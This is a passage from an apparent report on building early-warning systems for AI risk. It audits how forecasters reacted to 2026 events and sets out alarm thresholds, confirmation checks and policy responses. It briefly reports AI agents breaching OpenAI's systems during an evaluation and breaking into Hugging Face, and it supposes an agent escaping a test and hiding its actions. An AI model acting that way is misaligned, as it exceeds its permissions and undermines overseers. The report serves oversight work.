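Other people converted Anthropic's figures to Epoch AI's scale and got a score of about 161, which was on trend. A commenter pointed out that the conversion used the same data as Anthropic's index, so the two were not independent evidence. The conversion was also flawed because Anthropic had set the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, which made its scores too high.

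Todd also listed in advance what would change his mind, including METR's 80% figure and whether the next one or two big releases were above the ECI trend. That list is a good benchmark for his later revisions. METR's May figure was half the level he had named, which weakened the case for an acceleration. In April, he estimated that AI was speeding up overall progress only about 1.2-fold, far less than Anthropic staff implied when they reported being four times as productive. METR's November assessment put Anthropic's pace at about twice the old one. Todd's estimate may have been too low, or most of the speedup may have come after April.

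Other reactions are harder to date:

- *The AI Futures Project* updated its timelines just before the announcement and not again until 16 August, when they became only slightly shorter.
- *Sentinel's* 14% for a very costly cyberattack, on 20 April, had no earlier figure to compare it with.
- *A prediction market* had a contract on the best METR time horizon by August, which is close to an ideal question for this shock. Its price history around the announcement and 8 May still needs checking, as do Metaculus questions on AI capability.
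- *Shares in security companies* also need checking against the market as a whole on both dates. Their direction would be ambiguous, because a model that finds software flaws can replace some security products and increase demand for others.

The price of the time-horizon contract could show whether traders anticipated METR's measurement. If the price rose in April and hardly moved on 8 May, traders had already worked out roughly what METR would find. A large move on 8 May would mean they had waited for the measurement or guessed badly.

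### The Riemann hypothesis, November 2026

On Friday 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026) explains in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof was 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. On Saturday, independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checkers had accepted it.

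A trusted measurement followed this event very quickly. Alpöge's own timeline of results, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), ends on 16 November, so disclosure took four days and checking took one. By the morning of 21 November, the news had reached the general public through reports such as ABC News' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026).

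Forecasts from before the proof use different formats, but they can be compared once converted into yearly chances. If the chance is the same every year, a median date *m* years away implies a yearly chance of 1 − 0.5^(1/*m*). The earliest figure comes from a Metaculus question about all the unsolved Millennium Prize problems, each of which has a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. In June 2026, Coinrithm listed a contract from Manifold, a site where people trade with play money. The later Metaculus dates are from Mowshowitz and from Häggström's *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (2026), which also reports an estimate by the mathematician Terence Tao.

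| Date | Source | Forecast | Implied chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Metaculus, 21 forecasters | Median of December 2059 | 2% |
| June 2026 | Manifold, 85 forecasters | 42% that an AI program resolves it before 2035 | 6% |
| July 2026 | Metaculus, separate question | In the 2040s | 3–5% |
| October 2026 | Terence Tao | 2050 | 3% |
| Mid-November 2026 | Metaculus, same question as July | 2035 | 8% |

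The Metaculus crowd had good reasons to roughly double its implied yearly chance between July and mid-November. In August, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had raised the lower bound on the share of relevant zeros of the zeta function that satisfy it from 41.6% to 67.2%. Howlett's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* called this significant progress on a related problem. In September, as Kakaes reported in *Transformation*, 10,000 OpenAI agents resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the Millennium problems. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, each solving a well-known open problem, including one on a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis.

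The crowd still seems to have moved too little. An 8% yearly chance implies only about a 0.15% chance in any one week. A 50% yearly forecast would have given the week of the proof about nine times that probability. That is fairly strong evidence for the higher forecast, but this comparison includes the problem partly because somebody solved it. A fair audit would also score the crowd on equally famous problems that stayed open.

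Old forecasts explain some of the delay. Mowshowitz notes that many forecasters don't keep their numbers up to date, so the crowd probably expected a date somewhat earlier than 2035, though nowhere near 2026. Metaculus removes old forecasts automatically, but on such a distant question this takes years.

Manifold was ahead of Metaculus in the summer. Assuming a constant rate, Manifold's 42% implies a median of 2037 for a proof by AI alone, while the Metaculus crowd still expected a proof by anyone in the 2040s. Traders had exchanged only the equivalent of $105 in play money on the Manifold contract in a day, so this is one case of a thin market doing better than a crowd.

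A second play-money contract barely reflected the spring's news. Manifold's *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?* fell from 5% in December 2025 to 3% by April 2026. Even if the monthly chance of a proof had stayed constant, the shorter time left before the deadline would have lowered the forecast to about 3.4%.

An AI forecaster did worst. Mowshowitz reproduces a forecast in which Claude gave the hypothesis a 0.05% chance of being resolved within 40 days and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. The Metaculus median implied about 0.9% for the same period. Reviewing the forecast afterwards, Claude said its main error was not treating the question itself as a sign that a proof might already exist. If the 40 days ran to the end of the year, somebody asked the question on about 21 November, when the proof was already public and a search for recent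 news would have found it. This is a single forecast that somebody shared because it was so wrong, so it can't show how AI forecasters usually perform.

The Brier score would hardly separate the two forecasts. If the event happened, it would give 0.999 for 0.05% and 0.982 for 0.9%, although the second probability is 18 times the first. A builder who cares about rare events should also use a logarithmic score, which penalises a forecast much more the closer it is to zero when the event happens.

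### What the proof did to other forecasts

A question about the proof itself closes when the proof arrives, so it measures whether a source predicted the proof. To measure how the source reacted, we need a related question that stays open. The best available is P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose answer is easy to check is also easy to solve. On Kalshi, the price of a contract on P versus NP being resolved before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% in about a week.

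Mowshowitz considers this an overreaction, but also thinks that 5% was too low beforehand. Suppose the right probability was 20% before the news and 40% after it. The market then moved 45 points, from 5% to 50%, when only 20 were justified. That is a coefficient of 2.25, yet the market ended only 10 points too high, because 15 points of the move corrected the earlier underestimate. For an alarm, the final error matters more than the coefficient.

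The price can't isolate the effect of the Riemann proof either, because on 23 November Anthropic released a proof of another result that bears more directly on the contract. *167 Years, Then a Week* (Herbst, 2026) describes that result as a warm-up for P versus NP. Hourly prices from 20 to 23 November could show how much of the rise came before that release.

Prices for different deadlines were also hard to reconcile. On 25 November the market gave a 16% chance of a verified answer within the 37 days left in 2026. At the same daily rate, the chance before 2028 would be about 85%, but the market gave a little over 50%. Traders may have been acting on a rumour that a proof was nearly ready, in which case a higher daily rate in the early weeks would make sense. Mowshowitz thought the contracts showed both overreaction and underreaction, with the 16% too high and the prices for 2029 and later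 too low.

Metaculus had closed a related question, *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?*, to new forecasts, so its 58% from 182 forecasters could not change. A program that collects probabilities automatically would record a steady 58%, which could look as if the forecasters were unimpressed by the news. The program also needs to record whether each question is still open.

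Anthropic's own shares fell. They began trading at $111.50 on 19 November, the day before the announcement (CNA, *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*, 2026). On Monday 23 November, the first trading day after the independent checks, they missed a rally in other AI shares. They closed at $81.91 on 24 November, below their $83 IPO price (Faisal, *Anthropic Shares Sink Below $83 IPO Price*, 2026).

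The fall in Anthropic's share price does not show that investors thought the proof unimportant. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Slumps Below IPO Price*, mentions worries about spending on data centres, a scandal around Nvidia's chief executive and an analyst's view that the shares had been overpriced at the start, any of which may have lowered the price. To measure the effect of news on a share, an analyst normally compares its movement with how it moves on ordinary days. Anthropic's shares had traded for only one earlier day, the day of a record listing, which is not enough to show how they ordinarily move.

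The correct reaction to the Riemann proof could be a price of 100%, no change or 0%, depending on the question's wording. The proof has been checked by computer, so a question on whether the hypothesis is true has an answer. A contract on the prize would still be open, because the Clay Institute also requires that mathematicians understand the proof and broadly accept it, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026). Another Metaculus question asked when an AI "operating independently" would solve a Millennium problem and have the result published in a peer-reviewed journal. Alpöge worked with Claude and released code, so this proof does not meet those terms. Manifold's contract on OpenAI should fall to zero, since Anthropic proved the hypothesis first.

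People had long named this proof as a warning sign for dangerous AI. Häggström cites the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who said in 2024 that he would not want to meet an AI capable of it. Sutherland gave no probability, so we can't measure later revisions against his remark as we could with a conditional forecast.

### The breach at OpenAI, July 2026

The breach of 19 July happened during a security evaluation. OpenAI's short report on it was public by about 10 November, when dprkay linked to it, so the delay before outsiders could react was at most about 114 days. It may have been much shorter, because the date OpenAI first published the report still needs checking.

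The link came with a one-sentence description and no revised forecast. This comparison has no recorded reaction from a market, crowd or panel, and one would be hard to identify for two reasons. OpenAI's agents also broke into Hugging Face that summer, so a forecast about incidents at the company might have moved because of that better-known case. The report also surfaced within days of METR's assessment of Anthropic, so an auditor who matched only dates could wrongly attribute the AI Futures Project's revision of 10 November to the breach.

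A standing question would have helped, such as the monthly chance that an AI agent gains unauthorised access to its developer's systems. It would also need a rule for late disclosures. A question about whether a breach *occurred* in July may have to stay open for months. One about whether a company *disclosed* a breach by the end of July can close on time, but its probability may be low because companies keep breaches secret rather than because breaches are unlikely.

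### How far the comparison supports a ranking

In the table, "none" means that the source had no relevant forecast to move, and "unchecked" means that a dated history may exist.

| Source | DeepSeek R1 | Claude Mythos Preview | Riemann proof | OpenAI breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction markets | Unchecked | Relevant contract existed; movement unchecked | P versus NP contract rose from 5% to over 50% in about a week | Unchecked |
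| Share prices | Nvidia fell 17% after seven days, then rose 9% | Unchecked | Anthropic fell, with several other causes | Unchecked |
| Crowds | Unchecked | Sentinel at 14% within weeks, with no earlier figure | Metaculus moved from the 2040s to 2035 before the proof | Unchecked |
| AI forecasters | Unchecked | Unchecked | One forecast of 0.05% for 40 days | Unchecked |
| Panels and individual experts | No LEAP or AI Impacts survey at the time | AI Futures Project slightly earlier after four months | Tao at 2050 a month before | Unchecked |
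| Statistical models | None; both main scales came later | Estimate of 6 hours at 80%, against 3.1 measured | None; the scales don't forecast single theorems | None; the scales don't count incidents |

Only four of the 24 cells contain a dated forecast or price from both before and after the shock: Nvidia's shares, the AI Futures Project's timelines, the P versus NP contract and Anthropic's shares. Those four measure different things, and other news affected all of them, so we can't use them to rank the sources by speed or accuracy.

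Four events are too few to show which source is faster, though filling in the blanks would improve the table. If two sources are equally fast, there is a one-in-eight chance that one of them will beat the other in all four shocks. A source that is faster in 70% of shocks over the long run will win all four only 24% of the time. An auditor would need roughly 40 shocks to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, and more if several shocks come within a few weeks of each other, as the mathematical results of autumn 2026 did.

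The choice of events also favours some sources. R1 became famous largely because share prices fell, so including it guarantees that financial markets appear to react. The Riemann proof is on the list because it happened, which makes every cautious forecast look bad. A fairer test would include every event that meets a rule fixed in advance, such as each new METR record or each confirmed incident above a certain size, even if no source moved afterwards.

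The evidence for the coverage gaps is stronger than the evidence for the reaction speeds. It doesn't take 40 events to show that forecasters can't update a closed question, that a panel can't answer before it starts, or that a capability index won't reflect a security breach. People building a warning system can check for these gaps before the next shock by listing the events it should catch and finding an open, regularly updated question for each.

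## How to combine the sources and set the alarm

None of the sources reacted to the four shocks reliably enough for a warning system to depend on it alone. A builder has to pair a source that moves quickly with one that is slower but harder to fool, and decide in advance what each warning will lead to. The work has six steps:

1. List the decisions that the alarm is meant to serve.
2. Give each decision a fast source and a slower check that uses different data.
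3. Write down how far named events should move the forecast.
4. Set a threshold for each response from its costs.
5. Name the person who must respond, and set a deadline.
6. After each shock, compare what the system did with what it should have done.

### Decisions first, then sources

An alarm about AI risk in general doesn't tell anyone what to do. Each of these decisions needs its own forecast:

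| Decision | Fast source | Slower check | Who must respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give software owners early access to a new model, so that they can fix flaws | AI forecasters reading release notes and news, averaged over several runs | Outside tests of the model's hacking ability | The government's cyber agency |
| Limit a model's use inside the company that built it | The company's own test results and incident log | Outside evaluators who can read the records | The company's head of safety |
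| Delay a large training run | A break in the trend of the company's internal models | Staff interviews and a trial of how much AI speeds up research | The chief executive |

Markets and crowds can help with the first decision, mostly by showing the team where to look. If no test exists, a standby group of experts can provide the check within a few days.

Outsiders have no source of regular, fast information for the other two decisions. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three figures that could help: how much AI research AI systems perform, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company. The figures would be most useful for warning if every leading company published them monthly.

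Responses that take longer to prepare also need an earlier alarm. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) notes that a few weeks may have been enough for software owners to fix the flaws that Mythos could find, while vaccines and stocks of protective equipment take far longer to prepare. An alarm for biological risk therefore has to respond to weaker and earlier signs than one for software.

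### The probability that justifies a response

Let *C* be the cost of a needless response. Let *L* be the net loss that a needed response avoids, after subtracting what the response itself costs. If the danger is real with probability *p*, responding gains *L* with probability *p* and loses *C* with probability 1 − *p*. It is worthwhile when

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, and therefore when *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

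The invented figures below show how much the threshold depends on the response.

| Response | *C* | *L* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run an extra evaluation | $0.2 million | $19.8 million | 1% |
| Restrict a model's internal use for a month | $10 million | $90 million | 10% |
| Pause a large training run for six weeks | $300 million | $700 million | 30% |

If a company used a 30% threshold for everything, it would order evaluations far too late, but at 1% it would hardly ever be able to train a model.

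The evaluation helps only by changing a later decision, so its benefit is the value of the better decision multiplied by the chance that the result leads to it. If the company would go ahead whatever the result, the evaluation is not worth running at any probability.

Delay also raises the threshold. The pause costs $300 million whether or not it is needed, so the net figure in the table assumes that it prevents $1 billion of harm. If the warning comes so late that a pause would prevent only half of that harm, *L* falls to $200 million and the threshold rises to 60%. A slow forecast therefore rises late and must also reach a higher probability before anyone should act on it.

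The threshold should be lower before an irreversible step. Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that nobody may be able to undo the release of an open-source model or the export of chips. A two-week hold before the release causes little disruption and could prevent the whole loss, so a low probability of harm justifies it, while the same hold a day after the release might prevent none of the loss.

The formula is less helpful for catastrophes. Someone who considers the loss a thousand times the cost of a pause gets a threshold of 0.1%, and forecasters can't reliably tell 0.1% from 0.3%. Officials who accept that valuation should keep the precaution in place permanently instead of waiting for an alarm. People who agree on the forecast can still disagree about *L*, and therefore about whether to act. It's best for forecasters to estimate only *p*, and for the official who will answer for the decision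 to set and publish *C* and *L*.

### How often a first alarm is right

A threshold applies to the probability that the danger is real, which can be much lower than an alarm's detection rate suggests. Suppose that 5% of quarters contain a real acceleration in AI progress and that a trend detector catches 90% of them. It also sounds in 38% of the other quarters, the average false-alarm rate in Ho and colleagues' simulations. A second source then examines every alarm. It confirms 80% of the real ones and wrongly confirms 10% of the false ones. In 1,000 quarters, the results would be:

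| | Real acceleration | No acceleration | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All quarters | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| Detector sounds | 45 | 361 | 11% |
| Second source confirms | 36 | 36 | 50% |

The figures are illustrative. Only the 38% comes from a study, where it applied to whole simulated records of varying length rather than to quarters.

The first alarm is wrong about eight times in nine because so few quarters have an acceleration. If the check confirms the alarm, the probability of a real acceleration rises to about 50%, ten times what it was before any alarm. But the check also dismisses some real accelerations. Of the 50 that occur, the detector misses five and the check wrongly dismisses another nine, so together they catch 72%.

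These probabilities can be set against the thresholds above:

| Evidence so far | Chance of a real acceleration | Responses above their threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Detector silent | 0.8% | None |
| Detector sounds | 11% | Evaluation, restricted internal use |
| Detector sounds, check finds nothing | 2.7% | Evaluation |
| Detector sounds, check confirms | 50% | All three, including the pause |

The first alarm is usually false, but it is enough to justify responses that take little effort. It would be a mistake to wait for confirmation before running an evaluation, or to pause a training run on the first alarm alone.

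If both sources run every quarter, the builder can let either one trigger an evaluation. This would catch 98% of real accelerations but give a false alarm in 44% of quarters without one. That many false alarms may be tolerable if each triggers a $200,000 test, but not if each triggers a pause.

The answer also depends on how common accelerations are. A confirmed alarm is right 16% of the time if they occur in 1% of quarters, and 83% of the time if they occur in 20%. Analysts have identified three accelerations since the start of 2024, which suggests a rate above 5%. That estimate may be too high, because the accelerations were in three different series, which people examined partly because something seemed to have happened.

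### When the second source repeats the first

The calculation assumes that the check's errors are independent of the first source's, but the errors of two indexes built from the same benchmarks are not. Suppose that in some share of cases the second source repeats the first source's answer because both use the same data, and that in the rest its errors are independent, as before.

| Cases in which the check repeats the detector | Confirmed alarms that are real |
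|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| 10% | 35% |
| 25% | 25% |
| 50% | 17% |
| All | 11% |

Even a small overlap between the check and the detector does a lot of harm, because the check is useful mainly for rejecting 90% of false alarms. If it simply repeats the detector's result in a tenth of cases, it lets through 19% of false alarms instead of 10%. A less accurate check that uses interviews or computing records is therefore often a better choice than a very accurate one that uses the same benchmark scores as the detector.

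Independent institutions can also rely on the same data. METR and Anthropic both worked from Anthropic's internal figures in the autumn of 2026. METR added information from interviews and its own judgement of the records, but an error in the underlying scores could have misled both organisations. Before treating two sources as independent, the builder should trace each back to its original measurements.

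### Instructions written before the news

A team that first discusses the meaning of an event after it has happened will argue about the event and its consequences at once. It can settle part of the argument earlier by writing a likelihood ratio for each event it expects, as evidence that progress has accelerated. When the event happens, the team multiplies its current odds by that number. Here are some invented entries, for a forecast that starts at 5%:

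| Event | Likelihood ratio | New forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A new time-horizon record, at least 1.5 times the old one | 3 | 14% |
| A company reports that its internal progress is half as fast again | 6 | 24% |
| The same report, with most of the evidence redacted | 2.5 | 12% |
| Three months with no new record | 0.5 | 2.6% |

The last entry is easy to forget, but if a team writes entries only for bad news, its forecast can only rise. The redacted report needs an entry because real disclosures are often incomplete, as METR's was in November.

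The team must not multiply the ratios for two entries that come from the same model. If a company reports faster progress because of one new model, and METR then measures a record time horizon for that model, the two entries are largely the same evidence. The simplest safe rule is to use only the larger ratio until someone has worked out how much the smaller one adds.

Members should be free to depart from the written number, since no list will match the news exactly, but they should record the reason the same day. An auditor can then see whether the departures improved the forecast, or whether the team tends to find reasons for doing nothing.

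### Levels, and alarms that lapse

The table of responses implies a graded alert, with an evaluation at 1%, restrictions at 10% and a pause at 30%. Each level needs a response that the lower levels lack, because a change from yellow to orange that gives officials nothing new to do only distracts them.

The US government's response to Mythos shows what happens without intermediate levels. According to Leicht and Phillips-Robins, the White House set up a voluntary process in early June for companies to share models before release. Less than two weeks later, the administration banned access to Mythos worldwide and barred the release of OpenAI's latest model. It lifted both restrictions at the end of June. An intermediate response was already working, as companies such as Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks were using private access to Mythos to find and fix flaws in their own software. A prepared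 plan could have made wider private access the second level and specified what evidence would justify a ban and what would end it.

The threshold for leaving a level should also be lower than the threshold for entering it. Suppose a forecast is 28%, 31%, 29%, 32%, 27% and 31% in successive weeks. With a single threshold of 30%, the company would start a pause three times and end it twice. If it starts the pause at 30% and ends it only below 20%, it would start the pause once and keep it in place.

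The gap between the two thresholds can also come from costs. If $100 million of the pause's $300 million cost comes from stopping and restarting the machines, continuing a pause costs only $200 million. Continuing is then worthwhile at any probability above 20%, as long as it could still prevent the full $1 billion of harm.

Unconfirmed alarms need an expiry date, or they will accumulate until nobody knows which ones still matter. The date should depend on how long the check normally takes. If a check takes 30 days, an alarm still unconfirmed on day 30 should lapse, along with its restrictions.

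But the alarm should lapse only if someone has carried out the check. In the example, a check that finds nothing lowers the probability from 11% to 2.7%, but if no check takes place, it stays at 11%. If the company refused access or the evaluator had no staff free, the alarm should stay in force and pass to a more senior person. Otherwise a company could end an alarm by delaying its own inspection.

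Each level also needs a named person, a deputy for holidays, and a deadline for a written decision. The decision can be "no action" if it comes with a reason. After every shock, the team should record when the news broke, when the forecast moved, who decided what, and what the check found. It should do the same for a sample of quiet weeks, because if it reviews only alarms, it will never find the events that should have raised one but didn't. One false alarm is no reason to raise a threshold, because half of the confirmed alarms in the example are expected to be false.

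### Lessons from earthquakes and influenza

ShakeAlert, the US Geological Survey's earthquake warning system for the West Coast, involves the same choice on a scale of seconds. Sensors near where an earthquake starts detect its first, weaker waves, and the system warns people farther away before the strong shaking reaches them. A large earthquake takes time to grow, and at the beginning it can look like a small one. If strong shaking needs 20 seconds to reach a town, waiting 15 seconds to find out whether the earthquake becomes large leaves people five seconds to take cover. Alerting them after five seconds leaves 15, but many of those alerts will be for earthquakes that stay small.

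In *The limits of earthquake early warning*, Minson and colleagues (2018) calculated how much warning even a system with no technical delay could give. People who accept alerts for weak shaking get longer and more dependable warnings than people who want alerts only for strong shaking. In 2019, Minson and colleagues found that even knowing an earthquake's exact size and location would not make alerts accurate, because shaking varies so much from place to place. A system that alerts people only when it expects damaging shaking will often miss damage. For people who can tolerate false alerts, the best alert threshold is well below the level of shaking that causes damage.

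This follows from the cost formula. Suppose actual shaking typically differs from the prediction by a factor of two (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale). Damage then has a 16% chance when the prediction is half the damaging level, and about a 2% chance when it is a quarter. Someone who only has to crouch under a table should want the alert at a quarter, while a factory that loses a day's production by shutting down might wait for half. ShakeAlert's emergency alerts to phones accordingly go out for light shaking that rarely damages buildings.

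The alarm policy for earthquakes also suits extra AI evaluations, because running one, like crouching under a table, does little harm if the alarm is false. It doesn't suit training pauses, which are more disruptive. People also find out within a minute or so whether an earthquake warning was right, so they learn how far to trust the warnings, while a false AI alarm may remain in dispute for months.

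Google Flu Trends relied on a fast source and corrected it too little with a slower one. From 2008, Google used people's searches to estimate flu levels in the United States about a day behind events. Official figures, based on visits to doctors, took one to two weeks. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) found that Google's estimate was too high in 100 of 108 weeks from August 2011. In early 2013 it was more than double the official figure. An alarm based on these estimates would have sounded too early and too often.

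Even official figures that were three weeks old predicted the current level better than Google's estimate did. Combining the two sources worked better than using either alone, because the old official figures corrected the level and the searches added recent information. An AI warning team can do the same by recording how far its fast source differed from each later measurement and correcting the next fast estimate accordingly. The team has far fewer measurements than the influenza researchers had, so it should correct only errors that persist over many measurements.

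### Whether people stop responding

The cost formula counts each false alarm separately. It therefore understates their total cost if each one also makes people less likely to respond to the next alarm, an effect known as alarm fatigue.

Some evidence suggests the effect is serious. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave people a task interrupted by alarms of varying reliability, and most participants responded to roughly the share of alarms that were true. Officials who did the same would ignore eight out of nine first-stage alarms in the example, even though each one justifies an evaluation. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes in different parts of the United States and found that expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher where the false-alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher.

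Other studies found smaller effects. Dow and Cutter (1998), in *Crying Wolf*, surveyed coastal residents after two hurricanes in 1996 and found that an earlier false alarm had little influence on evacuation decisions. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, had participants use a computer's advice to decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. Participants followed the advice less when it included more false alarms, but slightly reducing false alarms made no significant difference. Telling participants the probability of frost improved their compliance and their decisions.

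The tornado study is the hardest to dismiss because it measured deaths, though areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways. The hurricane study covers only two storms, and the road study used imaginary roads, so nothing was at stake. Together, the studies suggest that frequent unexplained alarms make people less responsive to warnings, while a few alarms with an honest probability attached do much less harm. Nobody seems to have tested this on officials who receive warnings about AI.

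A builder can limit the damage from false alarms by choosing who receives each alarm. In the example, the detector goes off about 1.6 times a year, and a duty analyst should check each alarm. Only confirmed alarms, which come about once every three and a half years, need to reach a minister or chief executive. The message should state the probability, so that an alarm issued at 11% doesn't look like a failed prediction when nothing follows. When an alarm proves false, the team should publish what triggered it and how the check ruled it out.

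A warning team also has to avoid exaggerating. People who believe that only a frightening incident will lead to action have a reason to present a weak signal as a strong one. That may win attention once, but it makes others less likely to trust the next warning.

### A weekly council and the Super Intelligence Force

In the Oman Observer, the former US cybersecurity chief proposed a weekly AI risk council. It would have a regular schedule and one official who must decide, two of the parts that warning systems most often lack. The council would cover open-weight models and intelligence about foreign developers, and it would need neither a new agency nor a new law. Weekly meetings add an average of three and a half days to the delay, which is small compared with the 83 days between Anthropic's August risk report and METR's review of it.

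Each week, the council's central question would be which plausible interpretation of the signals is the most dangerous. This is a good way to notice a neglected risk, but it is less suitable for an alarm because experts could find a dangerous interpretation in almost any week. The council should also record how likely that interpretation is and whether the probability has changed since the last meeting. The article's historical cases, which include a memo about flight schools before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and engineers' warnings before the Challenger explosion, are all signals that preceded a disaster. Without a count of similar warnings that led to nothing, nobody can tell how often such a signal precedes a disaster. The council's assessments would be classified, but it could publish its numerical forecasts after a delay so that outsiders could check its record.

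The government has since created a body with some of these functions. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes a White House task force that adopted its charter on 15 October. One of its leaders, the defence official Emil Michael, is to build a system for AI companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks and other problems. The leaders told companies that they would not tolerate late notification, but participants didn't discuss any new rules at the first meeting. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the task force also commissioned a report on risks in three areas, including control of AI models. The task force's 120-day period ends on 12 February 2027.

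Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that six companies agreed in December to a first set of deadlines. Each will form an internal monitoring team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. By the end of January they are to have minimum internal standards for safety controls, and they aim to hold a board-level review. The auditors could become the slower check that an alarm needs. But the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish, so an alarm that waits for their findings has no set expiry date. A 30-day deadline for a first finding would help more than an earlier hiring date.

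A new reporting system can cause a false alarm. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, cites Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who notes that companies are under more pressure to disclose incidents that harm others than those they contain within their own systems. If companies now report a fifth of all incidents and the new system raises that to three-fifths, the count will triple even if the danger stays the same. The task force should also ask companies for past incidents, and start measuring any trend only once reporting has settled.

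### Acceleration thresholds and powers to stop

A company's threshold for faster progress works as an alarm only if everyone reads it the same way. Anthropic had to clarify its own threshold in version 3.1 of its safety policy. The previous version referred to compressing two years of progress into one, which readers could take to mean doubling either the rate of progress in AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers. If software progress grows with the square root of research work, as in the estimate described earlier, doubling researchers' productivity speeds it up only 1.4-fold, so an alarm set for doubled productivity would sound long before one set for doubled progress in capabilities.

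A threshold of exactly two is also hard to apply to an uncertain estimate. METR's estimate for Anthropic is 1.9, and Bot Mutiny gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the error is roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 40% chance that the true figure exceeds two. Other reasonable analyses would change that percentage, but a company could still agree in advance to restrict internal use once the chance of having crossed the threshold passes 10%, and to take stronger measures at 30%.

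Forethought's proposal comes closest to a two-stage alarm. Companies would measure software progress every two months and test whether a new model can do enough of a set of research tasks by itself, perhaps five out of ten. If a model passes but staff doubt that it could speed up research much, the company would pause and give a few employees access for a randomised trial. If the company then decided to proceed, it would review the decision monthly for six months. The trial is a good check because it measures people's work directly and doesn't reuse the test scores.

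The case for pausing at the first stage is doubtful. Forethought wants the test to be so easy that no dangerous model could fail it, so many harmless models will pass too. If such an alarm were right 11% of the time, a pause would be worthwhile only if the harm avoided were at least eight times the harm done by a needless pause. Someone who expects an uncontrolled acceleration to be catastrophic will readily accept that. For others, restricting internal use during the trial would be a more proportionate first step.

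Governments mostly lack the power to respond. In November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the British House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop among ten gaps in the rules for AI. A warning system needs incident reports to inform its forecasts and the power to act on them, and the forecasts can't make up for the lack of either.

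*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a draft SAFE AI Act that would let a US federal body limit how fast a company's AI capabilities grow. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt development almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start after 18 months. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they would double five times in that period, a 32-fold increase. Until then, officials would have few milder responses available, so at each alarm they would have to choose between stopping a company and doing nothing. Another bill, the Kill Switch Act, would back emergency orders with fines of up to $20 million a day, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). The fines would strengthen a response but wouldn't help officials decide when one was justified.

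### Preparing for ambiguous incidents

The next serious warning may be an incident that reasonable people interpret differently. An AI agent might break out of a test because it was pursuing a goal of its own, because someone had set up the test badly, or because an outsider had tampered with it. Each explanation calls for a different response, and it may take weeks to collect the evidence to tell them apart.

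A team can prepare by agreeing in advance on a response that makes sense under all the explanations. After a breakout, it could preserve the records, suspend that agent's access to outside systems and ask other companies whether they have seen anything similar. These steps cause little disruption, so they are justified even when the probability of real danger is low. The team can also list the findings that would distinguish between the explanations, such as whether the agent tried to hide what it had done, and give each a likelihood ratio.

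Mild first steps also encourage companies to report. Leicht and Phillips-Robins worry that after the sudden ban on Mythos, executives who find a dangerous biological capability might hesitate to tell the government. If a company knows that its first report will lead to a joint investigation rather than an immediate ban, it has less to lose by reporting early. The government should keep the power to impose a ban and say beforehand what evidence would lead to one.

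Teams can rehearse with an old case. The break-in at Hugging Face is a good choice because for several days nobody knew that the agents belonged to OpenAI. An organiser can hand out the facts in the order they emerged and note when each participant's forecast crosses a threshold, whom they call and whether that person answers. If the alarm sounds only after participants learn whose agents they were, the team needs instructions for large automated intrusions of unknown origin.
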